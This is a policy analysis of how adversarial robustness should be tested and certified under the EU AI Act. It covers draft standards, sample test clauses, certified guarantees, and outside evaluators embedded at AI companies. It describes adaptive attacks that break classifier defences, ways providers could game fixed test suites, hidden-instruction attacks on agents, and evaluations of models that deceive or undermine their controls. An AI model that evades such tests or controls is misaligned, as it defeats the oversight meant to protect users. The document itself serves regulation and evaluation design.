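High-risk systems include many that employers, schools and police forces use, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires these systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change how the systems behave by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

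The article barely specifies the test. It sets no limit on how much the attacker may change an input, no level of attacker knowledge and no pass mark. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its accuracy under attack. Under the article, the Commission must also encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. However, the article puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of changed outputs. A robustness benchmark under the Act could therefore leave out attacks.

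The words "where appropriate" also need interpretation. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of medical image classifiers. One tested a kidney cancer classifier against six attacks, each at three strengths. The other took a tuberculosis classifier trained on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States, without any attacks. Each test suited the risks its researchers had in mind. A standard should specify which risks make adversarial testing necessary, or providers will decide for themselves.

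Robust accuracy mainly measures prevention, which is only one of the Act's five kinds of measure. A provider might accept that some altered images will fool the classifier but block any user who sends hundreds of them. To give credit for this, a requirement has to define a successful attack for the whole system, including its monitoring and query limits. But query limits would do little to stop an attacker who owns a copy of the product and can search for altered images offline.

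*Article 55* covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their providers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. These requirements are in tension because a standardised protocol suggests a fixed procedure, while the most effective attack on a new defence is usually tailored to it. According to *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, either the provider or independent outsiders may do the testing.

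Providers can use a code of practice to show that they meet these duties. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognises that they will often need methods at least as advanced as the state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out systemic risk. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a summary from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, explains that evaluations must match the abilities of likely misusers. The institute's companion summary, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), lists the access that outside evaluators should get, including the model's gradients and the version with the fewest safety mitigations.

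This is close to what an adaptive attacker needs. The version with the fewest mitigations shows what the model can do, but an evaluator who wants to break a defence also needs the defended version.

### Application dates and late standards

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. It did so mainly because standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

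High-risk systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly, although providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption could discourage providers from repairing older systems. If an attack breaks an older classifier and the provider adds a new defence, the change might be significant enough to bring the whole system under the Act. Guidance that exempted security fixes would remove this disincentive but would also let providers release new defences untested.

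The technical detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal of the EU cites a standard, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume that the provider complies with the corresponding part of the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports slow progress. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, and following the code of practice gives no presumption of conformity.

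### The draft cybersecurity standard

The most important standard for adversarial testing is prEN 18282, which two European standards bodies sent out for comment in May 2026. According to its introduction, in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard is meant to support Article 15(5). Its catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

The contents list is encouraging because Clause 11, on verification and testing, has headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. Another heading, "Life cycle triggers", suggests that some events during a product's life will require new tests.

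But the clause takes up only about three pages, and adversarial testing about one. The complete settings of AutoAttack would hardly fit, and none of the annexes has a title that suggests test procedures. The draft also has no normative references, so it doesn't make any other document's test method compulsory. It therefore probably leaves the choice of attacks to the provider or tester, who could use adaptive attacks but could also choose an easy one.

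The definition of an adversarial example could affect which attacks testers try. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines it as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Article 15 sets no size limit and refers to inputs designed to make the model err. A large printed patch on a road sign might fall outside the draft's definition of an adversarial example, although it would fit the draft's broader definition of model evasion. A testing requirement should use the term "model evasion" and state separately which changes to the input are permitted.

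The introduction also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. This is sensible for a company that builds on another firm's model and cannot see its weights. Such a company could instead give the evaluator black-box access and more queries. But a provider might also argue that experts in adaptive attacks are too scarce or expensive. The standard should limit the exception to cases where the provider offers a replacement test and shows that the test can find known weaknesses.

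ISO and IEC have also been working on red teaming in ISO/IEC 42119, their series on testing AI. An international standard could give laboratories a shared method, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity under the Act unless it also became a harmonised European standard.

### Four sample clauses

The clauses below apply four different approaches to the same image classifier. Their figures are placeholders. The first names a fixed attack suite:

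> The laboratory shall run AutoAttack, in the code version listed in Annex A, on 200 test images, with changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value. The system passes if it still classifies at least 100 images correctly.

An outcome clause states what the product must withstand and leaves the test open:

> For at least half of the test images, no change of up to 8/255 to each colour value shall make the system give a wrong answer, even if the attacker knows its weights and defences.

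A process clause requires a serious attempt to break the system:

> An evaluator with access to the system's weights, code and design documents shall spend 20 to 30 working days designing attacks specific to the system and shall record every attack tried. The provider shall correct each weakness found or justify leaving it.

A two-stage clause combines a fixed baseline with an adaptive attempt:

> (a) The laboratory shall run the fixed attacks in Annex A on 200 test images. The system fails if it classifies fewer than 100 correctly. (b) Otherwise, an evaluator with access to the system's weights, code and design documents shall spend 20 to 30 working days designing attacks for it, and shall run them on the same images. (c) An image counts as correctly classified only if the system withstands every attack on it in both stages. The system passes if at least 100 images meet this condition.

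The number of images has to be small enough that the slowest tailored attack can be run on all of them. The attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All sampled 2 million points per image, or 2 billion points for 1,000 images and 400 million for 200. Using 200 images instead of 1,000 raises the sampling error from about three percentage points to about seven. A scheme could use more images for the baseline, but it would then have to specify a separate number for each stage.

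European law already uses several of these approaches. Article 15(5) is an outcome requirement without a stated attacker, and the code of practice mostly prescribes a process. The Digital Omnibus sets a more specific outcome requirement by banning AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material needs adequate safeguards. Under the European Union's explanation of the ban, the test is whether the safeguards work despite "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" that involves no significant technical modification. That wording loosely describes an attacker, and probably covers someone who rewords a request but not someone who retrains an open model to remove its safeguards.

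The table compares the four clauses.

| Clause | Can a laboratory verify it? | Can a provider game it? | Does it age? | Does it treat applicants equally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Yes, by running it again | Easily | Quickly, when new kinds of defence appear | Same attacks, unequal difficulty |
| Outcome | It can confirm a failure, but rarely a pass | Mainly by narrowing the threat model | The wording lasts, but a product's status can change overnight | Same standard, unequal scrutiny |
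| Process | It can verify the effort, but not easily the quality | By obstructing the evaluator or choosing a weak one | Slowly | Depends on the evaluator |
| Two-stage | It can repeat the baseline and replay failures | As for the process clause | Mainly in its list of fixed attacks | Same minimum, then depends on the evaluator |

### Verifying and gaming each clause

A fixed suite of attacks is the easiest requirement to verify, but also the easiest to game. With a pass mark of 50%, Ensemble Everything Everywhere and the classifier with dummy outputs would both have passed on CIFAR-10, although tailored attacks reduced their accuracy to well below 50%.

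The outcome clause describes true robust accuracy, which is what the regulator cares about. A laboratory can prove that a product fails by storing successful attacks on 101 of the 200 images, but it needs a mathematical proof to confirm that a product conforms. The clause also discourages testing, because a provider can sincerely declare that its product conforms without looking for weaknesses, but not after a search shows that the product is illegal.

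A provider allowed to choose the perturbation limit could also make the threat model easier by choosing a small one. A limit of 2/255 is much easier to defend against than 8/255, but the results would look similar to a buyer who doesn't read the details. The standard therefore has to set the limit for each type of use, or at least require the provider to justify it based on how real attackers could reach the system.

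The 20 days of work required by the process clause do not guarantee a competent attack. An evaluator might spend most of them getting the software to run, as happened with old research code when *AutoAdvExBench* was built. The 20 days should therefore start only when the evaluator has a working copy and has reproduced its accuracy on unaltered images. The clause should also check the quality of the attack. It could require the evaluator to pass Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-weakness test with a score of at least 0.95, attack every component that affects the answer, and test the model with each added defence removed. These checks would not expose every poor attack, but they would catch many of the mistakes that researchers have made in evaluating their own defences.

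The process clause also lacks a pass mark. If the evaluator breaks the classifier on 90% of images and the provider offers the justification that attackers are rare, the clause produces a useful record but doesn't keep a weak product off the market. The two-stage clause avoids this by counting the results of the adaptive attacks towards the verdict. The provider gains little by tuning the product to the baseline, since a high baseline score only leads to the next stage.

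### Ageing and equal treatment

Tamponi and colleagues warn that technology moves faster than standardisation and that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took 41 months from the Commission's request to publication. An attack suite that the drafters chose at the start would have been more than three years old by then.

A standard that names a fixed attack, such as AutoAttack, may work well for years on conventional adversarially trained models but be useless for testing a new kind of defence from the day that defence appears.

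Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository of recommended methods, which the standards bodies would maintain and to which providers could submit new ones. Submissions would be only informative until an official update. For adversarial testing, evaluators could learn about a new attack immediately, but a laboratory could ignore it until the update. The two-stage clause reduces the harm from this delay, because the second-stage evaluator can use any attack, whether or not it has been officially adopted.

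A clause that refers to "the state of the art" instead of a list of attacks keeps up with research, but it is unclear what the clause required on a particular day. The standard could fix this by requiring evaluators to consider attacks published up to a stated date, such as one month before the test begins.

Neither a fixed suite nor an outcome clause guarantees equal treatment. A fixed suite subjects every applicant to the same attacks, but these may be strong against one design and weak against another, as they were with the MeanSparse models and their base models. An outcome clause applies the same standard to every design, but outsiders will attack a famous product more often than an obscure one, so the famous product's provider is more likely to have a violation exposed.

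Giving evaluators equal time for every product is not entirely fair either. A complicated defence takes longer to understand, so a 20-day limit could favour providers who add unnecessary parts. A better rule would give evaluators more time for each unfamiliar component and less for a conventional adversarially trained model. Applicants would then face different amounts of testing, but they could read the rule before designing the product. No wording of the requirement can fully remove differences in evaluators' skill.

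For a language model, the clause also has to specify the number of queries, what each side remembers from earlier rounds and who judges the replies. A clause for an office agent might allow 800 queries per case, fail the system if hidden instructions succeed in more than 20% of cases, and require the agent to complete a minimum share of ordinary tasks.

### Legal certainty

The obvious objection to an adaptive stage is that nobody can predict what the evaluator will try. Tamponi and colleagues explain that the Commission asked for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures. One criterion for assessing the resulting standards is that their mandatory parts leave no room for arbitrary choices, and an expert's choice of attack looks like one. The Digital Omnibus also cites legal certainty as a reason to have the supporting measures in place before the high-risk rules apply.

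A standard can partly address the unpredictability of adaptive testing by fixing everything except the attack. The provider can then know in advance the permitted changes, the evaluator's access, the minimum and maximum effort, the source of the test images and the pass mark. The maximum effort matters as much as the minimum, because without it an evaluator could keep trying until an attack succeeded. If the product fails, the provider can check the verdict by replaying the successful attacks.

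Neither a manufacturer of water pipes nor the provider of an AI system can be certain of passing a certification test, but the manufacturer can run exactly the same test before applying and the provider cannot. This is a real disadvantage for the provider, and it is easy to miss in comparisons with ordinary product testing. The provider can reduce it by first paying for its own adaptive test, which regulators should want to encourage.

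A fixed suite would give less certainty than it seems to. It makes certification predictable, but Article 15(5) requires the system itself to be resilient. A presumption of conformity can be rebutted, and a public attack that breaks the product would be good evidence against conformity. The provider might then have to withdraw a product that it had reasonably believed to be safe.

The law could treat attacks discovered after certification separately. For example, a provider might have to assess the damage from a new attack within 30 days and repair the product or warn its users, but its earlier sales would remain lawful. Providers would then know the legal consequences of a later discovery, even though they could not predict it. This seems a better way to provide legal certainty than treating the attacks listed in an annex as the only ones that matter.

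Replaying successful attacks helps less when two applicants get evaluators of different ability, because reproducing one applicant's failures does not correct the other's undeserved pass. However, a fixed test suite also passes products that should fail, and it does so consistently when a defence happens to stop the suite's attacks without being robust to others.

### Mathematical guarantees in place of attacks

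A provider could avoid much of this uncertainty by proving that no permitted change alters the model's answer. The usual methods trace all possible changes through the network or use randomised smoothing, in which the system classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives the most common answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, present the formula for the smoothing guarantee. The answer stays the same for any change smaller than

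$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The system estimates from samples how often each answer occurs, so $p_1$ is a cautious low estimate for the most common answer and $p_2$ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. The guarantee holds only with high probability. If $\sigma=0.25$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, then $r$ is about 0.32.

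That number measures the total size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which range from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a total of about 1.74, more than five times the guaranteed distance. If an attacker changes every value equally, the guarantee covers changes of only up to about 1.5/255 per value, so it would be of little use under the sample clauses, even though "guaranteed up to 0.32" might sound impressive to a buyer. More noise can extend the guarantee but also makes the images harder to classify.

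Where the guarantee does cover the threat model, it is very attractive for certification because another laboratory can check the calculation and later attacks can't refute it. The guarantee also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Suppose the system is guaranteed to classify 40% of test images correctly, and the best attack reduces its accuracy to 55%. Its true robust accuracy is then between 40% and 55%, so these results don't settle whether it meets a pass mark of 50%. If the guarantee covered 52% of the images, the system would pass without attack testing.

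Cullen and colleagues argue that, in practice, these guarantees may provide more "security theater" than security. They point out that a guarantee shows that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that gives every image the same answer would receive a guarantee on all of them. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a guarantee for its wrong answer, so a user cannot use the guarantee to tell whether an input is genuine.

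This problem is smaller in a laboratory than in use. The laboratory starts from unaltered images and knows the correct answers, so it can count only the images that the system classifies correctly and with a guarantee. But the provider should not show users a guarantee beside each answer as if it proved the answer right. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use the guaranteed distances to guide their search. A certificate should state the overall share of images classified correctly and with a guarantee, while the figures for individual inputs should stay confidential.

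Computing requirements and narrow coverage also limit the method. Tracing all changes through a network takes more time and memory as the model grows, and it restricts how developers can build the network. Smoothing works with almost any model and runs easily on many processors at once, but it needs many noisy copies of the input for each answer. Most of this research covers classifiers and changes of limited numerical size. The guarantee may not cover a rotated image, and for a general-purpose language model there is no obvious measure of distance that separates harmless rewording from an attack.

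Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that some protection is better than none. They accept this but fear that buyers will hear "guarantee" and neglect other security measures. Their concern is reasonable, though it is mainly about how providers describe the result, and a standard can control that. The two-stage clause could accept a guarantee as follows:

> The evaluator need not attack an image if a mathematical guarantee covers every change the threat model permits. The laboratory shall check the proof and its implementation, and the certificate shall state which changes the guarantee covers.

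## Who carries out the adaptive test

The sample clauses do not specify who employs whoever carries out the tailored attacks. The employer usually controls what the tester can see and often has a stake in the result. The table compares six possible testers as they would typically work today.

| Tester | Access | Incentive | Skill in tailored attacks | Who bears the cost | How others can check the result |
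|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own team | Everything | To pass, but also to avoid a public failure later | Knows the system best, shares its designers' blind spots | Provider, cheaply | Replay failures, but take a clean result on trust |
| Contracted specialist | Whatever the contract allows | To win the next contract | Potentially the highest | Provider, at specialist rates | Only as far as the provider releases the report |
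| Accredited laboratory | Whatever the scheme requires | To keep both its customers and its accreditation | Uneven, though an outside body assesses it | Provider, including a share of accreditation costs | The certifier and the accreditation body can inspect its records |
| Notified body | Documents and data, with the weights as a last resort | To win customers, under a legal duty of independence | Probably thin at first | Provider, through fees | A national authority supervises it |
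| Government institute | By agreement, unless a law grants it | No sales to protect, but political pressure is possible | High in a few countries | Taxpayers | Hard if the work stays confidential |
| Open competition or bounty | Usually queries only | To find failures | Very varied | Whoever funds the prizes | Replay winning entries, but a lack of entries shows little |

Incentives matter most when attacks fail, because anyone can verify a successful attack by replaying it. OpenAI describes the outside evaluations it commissions as open-ended, with teams applying their own methods, which suits adaptive attacks. But a specialist who stops after ten days and reports no weakness pleases the client, and nobody can easily tell whether more time would have exposed one. A certification scheme could weaken this incentive by choosing the specialist itself and paying a fixed fee, whatever the outcome,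 from a fund that all applicants contribute to.

Participants in a competition have the opposite incentive, since they earn money only by breaking the system. The crowd in Nasr and colleagues' competition broke every combination it faced, but most of those attacks needed no access to the weights. If a tailored attack takes an expert 25 days and the expert's time is worth $1,000 a day, a $20,000 prize would not attract that expert even if success were certain. With a one-in-four chance of winning, the prize would have to exceed $100,000. A bounty may therefore go unclaimed only because it was too small. Competitions seem more useful after certification, as a continuing source of new attacks.

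Lack of time is a problem for all outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research is a safety evaluator that wants deeper access, so it has an interest in this argument. A robustness certificate should be based on attacks against the final version, but an evaluator who gets it a week before launch has no time to design an attack for it.

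### The routes in the AI Act

Article 43 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, determines who must assess a high-risk system before it goes on sale. In some cases it requires a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to carry out third-party conformity assessment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
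| Other sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. General-purpose models do not go through any of these routes, and the Act requires no certificate for them.

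When a provider assesses its own system, it follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines the technical documentation to see whether the product does too. It also confirms that the design process and the post-sale monitoring plan match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to attack a recruitment system before it goes on sale, regardless of how much harm a manipulated system could do. A harmonised standard could still call for tailored attacks, but the provider would judge their quality.

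Annex VII, the procedure for notified bodies, provides a better basis for adaptive testing. The notified body can require the provider to carry out further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. The wording does not limit the notified body to fixed procedures.

The notified body's access to the model is more restricted. It gets the training and test data where relevant, but it can obtain the trained model and its parameters only by a reasoned request, after exhausting all other reasonable means of verification. The law thus makes white-box access a last resort, whereas research on image classifiers normally starts with it. A notified body would have a good reason to request this access, since a failed black-box attack cannot support a claim of robustness against an attacker who has the weights. It would be simpler if the harmonised standard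 listed the weights among the things an evaluator needs.

A provider that builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model may have no weights to give an evaluator. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that the model and the agent are regulated separately, with different obligations for each provider. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access, so the provider should negotiate an evaluator's access before signing. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An adaptive test would be of little use for such an agent, because the result might not apply to its later behaviour.

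### What a provider can establish alone

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out a full self-certification of the facial emotion recognition software in RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's expression and the film changes in response. They used the German research organisation Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue, a detailed questionnaire that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

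They had earlier applied the catalogue to the original software, but nobody was developing it any more, so they could only list its failures. This time they rebuilt the model to repair it. The first assessment found too little information about race and age in the data to judge fairness, and technical tests exposed uneven performance and gaps in the documentation. The team changed the training and test data, improved the model and assessed it again. The revised model was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

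The best argument for assessment by the provider is that it can fix a weakness and test again the same day, while an outside evaluator can only report it. Autischer and colleagues found that technical tests can reveal reliability problems that a review of documents would miss. Annex VI consists mainly of checking documents and processes, so a provider that follows it with little testing could overlook such problems.

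The study is weaker as a model for certifying robustness against attackers. The team assessed only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and safety and security was not one of them. It left out others for lack of time, although some carried the same level of risk. This was reasonable for a study of the certification process. A company under pressure to release a product could make the same choice for worse reasons, and an outsider who saw only the statement "meets the criteria" would not know that any dimensions had been left out. The same people also rebuilt the system, improved it and judged the result.

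The provider of this system could not currently self-certify under the AI Act. Emotion recognition counts as a biometric use, and providers of biometric systems can self-certify through internal control only if they have harmonised standards or common specifications to apply. If neither is ready by December 2027, the provider will need a notified body. The delay in the standards therefore sends more biometric systems to outside assessors while leaving those assessors without an agreed method. Autischer and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that the catalogue is useful preparation for the formal procedure but does not replace it.

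### Where the Cyber Resilience Act changes the route

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, including most software and connected devices. It is due to apply in full from 11 December 2027. When such a product is also a high-risk AI system, Article 12 links the Act to the EU's AI Act.

The product counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure, so a recruitment system stays under internal control.

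The exception covers products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical. If the AI Act would let the provider assess such a product alone, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures apply to its cybersecurity instead. In the lower class of important products, which includes network management systems, the manufacturer can avoid an outside assessment only by fully applying harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable European certification scheme. The higher class, which includes firewalls, always requires an outside assessment. Network management software whose AI serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure might fall under this exception.

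The exception gives some AI systems an outside security assessor that the AI Act alone would not require, but it does not guarantee that the assessor can attack a machine-learning model. Nannini and colleagues report that ETSI is writing seventeen standards under the Cyber Resilience Act for products such as browsers, routers and operating systems. An evaluator trained on these standards could check passwords and software updates competently and still miss an adversarial example. The certifier should therefore closely examine how the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the protection that Article 15 requires.

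### Accreditation for attacks that a laboratory designs

An accreditation body normally assesses a testing laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence. The laboratory must define the skills each role needs and authorise people for particular tasks, including developing methods. It must keep looking for threats to its impartiality, such as commercial pressure from a client, and reduce or remove them. It must also evaluate the uncertainty of its results and compare its performance with other laboratories' where such comparisons are available and appropriate.

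The standard recommends published methods but explicitly allows methods that a laboratory has developed itself, so it does not exclude bespoke attacks from accredited work. The laboratory must plan the development, assign it to competent people and validate the method by showing that it is fit for its intended use. It can do this by testing reference samples with known properties, varying the conditions, or comparing its results with those of another method or laboratory.

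An attack that an evaluator may use only once is still hard to validate. A chemist can validate a new method on samples of known composition and then use it for years. An evaluator who breaks a new defence has tried the attack on only that defence, and it may be useless against the next applicant's.

A better approach would be to validate the laboratory's way of working and treat each attack as one application of it. That way of working could include the indicators of failure and the other checks suggested for the process clause. A successful attack needs little further validation, because another laboratory can replay it. When attacks fail, the laboratory needs evidence that its evaluators usually find existing weaknesses. Trials with planted weaknesses could provide that evidence.

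Accreditation bodies already offer flexible scopes, which let a laboratory add or modify methods within a defined field without seeking approval for each one. This might suit expert-designed attacks, but it is uncertain whether the bodies would accept "designing attacks on image classifiers" as a field, and they would need assessors who understand the work. If they refused, a scheme could treat the expert as an inspector under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, but a client might find the results harder to compare.

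A provider's own laboratory can be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 if it manages the risks to its impartiality, so accreditation does not guarantee independence from the provider. The AI Act is stricter with notified bodies, which may not design or sell the systems they assess or provide consultancy on them. A firm that helped an applicant build its defence could therefore not certify that applicant's system.

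No public scheme seems to accredit laboratories specifically for tailored attacks on AI. Autischer and colleagues note that certification bodies already offer certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company could hold the certificate while selling a classifier that is easy to fool. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. It can help a reader judge an evaluator's access and independence, but not the evaluator's skill.

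### The supply of testers

A few people recur throughout the research on broken defences, and a few organisations recur in the evaluation of advanced language models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It reports on its website that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so lack of money is probably not the main limit on the best-known evaluators, although smaller ones may be less well funded.

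A single thorough assessment can take a lot of scarce time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on an AI news site, reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. This is about 28 person-weeks, roughly five to seven times the 20 to 30 working days in the sample clauses. METR was assessing one question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than robustness, so the comparison indicates only the scale of the work.

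Certification would need many more evaluators. If 500 products a year each required an adaptive test of 25 working days, the tests would take 12,500 days. That would occupy about 63 full-time evaluators, each testing for 200 days a year. An industry could train that many people within a few years, but far fewer have published tailored attacks that broke several strong defences. These researchers also specialise, so someone who studies deception in language models may have no experience with medical images. Automated search could save them some time on conventional designs.

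A notified body must have its own competent staff, but the AI Act lets it subcontract particular tasks if the provider agrees. The provider can withhold agreement to protect trade secrets, for example by rejecting a consultant who also works for a competitor, but it can also refuse an attacker with a reputation for breaking every system they test. A scheme could limit such refusals by publishing a list of approved specialists and requiring the provider to give a specific reason, such as a conflict of interest, for rejecting one.

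### Embedded assessors

Some AI companies have recently let outsiders work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October 2026. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise in how evaluations can go wrong, no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

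OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, as described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire analyses how models work internally.

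The table compares the publication terms of three of these arrangements.

| Assessor and company | People and time | What the company can have removed | Other publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anything in preset categories of sensitive information; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Anthropic cannot veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Information from talks with employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
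| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Both of the OpenAI assessors in the table may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also let Apollo Research report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These rights are valuable because a reader who knows what an evaluator could not see can give a clean result less weight. A certification scheme could adopt them with little change.

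METR's first report after its stay at Anthropic shows the limits of publishing conclusions without the evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A committee of the UK Parliament asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

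Secrecy towards the public is also normal in certification, and nobody should publish a working attack on a product in use. But in certification, an independent body reads the complete evidence before it decides. Byrne's second request would create something similar. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members oversee the company but are not a third party.

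The assessors' independence is disputed. Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before the October announcement, that METR had too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Disclosure helps, but a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025 would also have to act on such a risk, for example by keeping a friend or former partner of the client's staff off the team. The assessors are more independent financially. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic apart from free use of the models, and Transluce accepts none from OpenAI beyond computing and facilities.

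OpenAI also keeps considerable control over the work. It approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for further access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. If Goodfire works on OpenAI's behalf and under its control, its work would be first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's vocabulary.

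Like conformity assessment, these arrangements use outside experts and produce written reports. In some respects they go further, because Annex VII gives a notified body no routine access to training runs or internal staff. But they don't measure systems against a fixed requirement, so no system can pass or fail, and no company loses the right to sell a model because of a bad report. Each assessor also negotiates its own terms, which makes companies hard to compare. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. Most of the work also concerns what models do on their own initiative, whereas an adaptive robustness test concerns what an attacker can make them do.

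### The American commitment to hire auditors

In the United States, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to "monitor model safety", in the White House's words (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The companies are also to form internal safety teams by that date. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

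The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the listed commitments covers what the auditors may publish or what a company may redact, so these terms could be weaker than those of the embedded assessors. The order of the dates also makes it hard to treat the audits as certification, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The companies will also set those standards themselves. An auditor could check whether a company follows its standards, but if they don't require tailored attacks, the auditor would have no such requirement to check.

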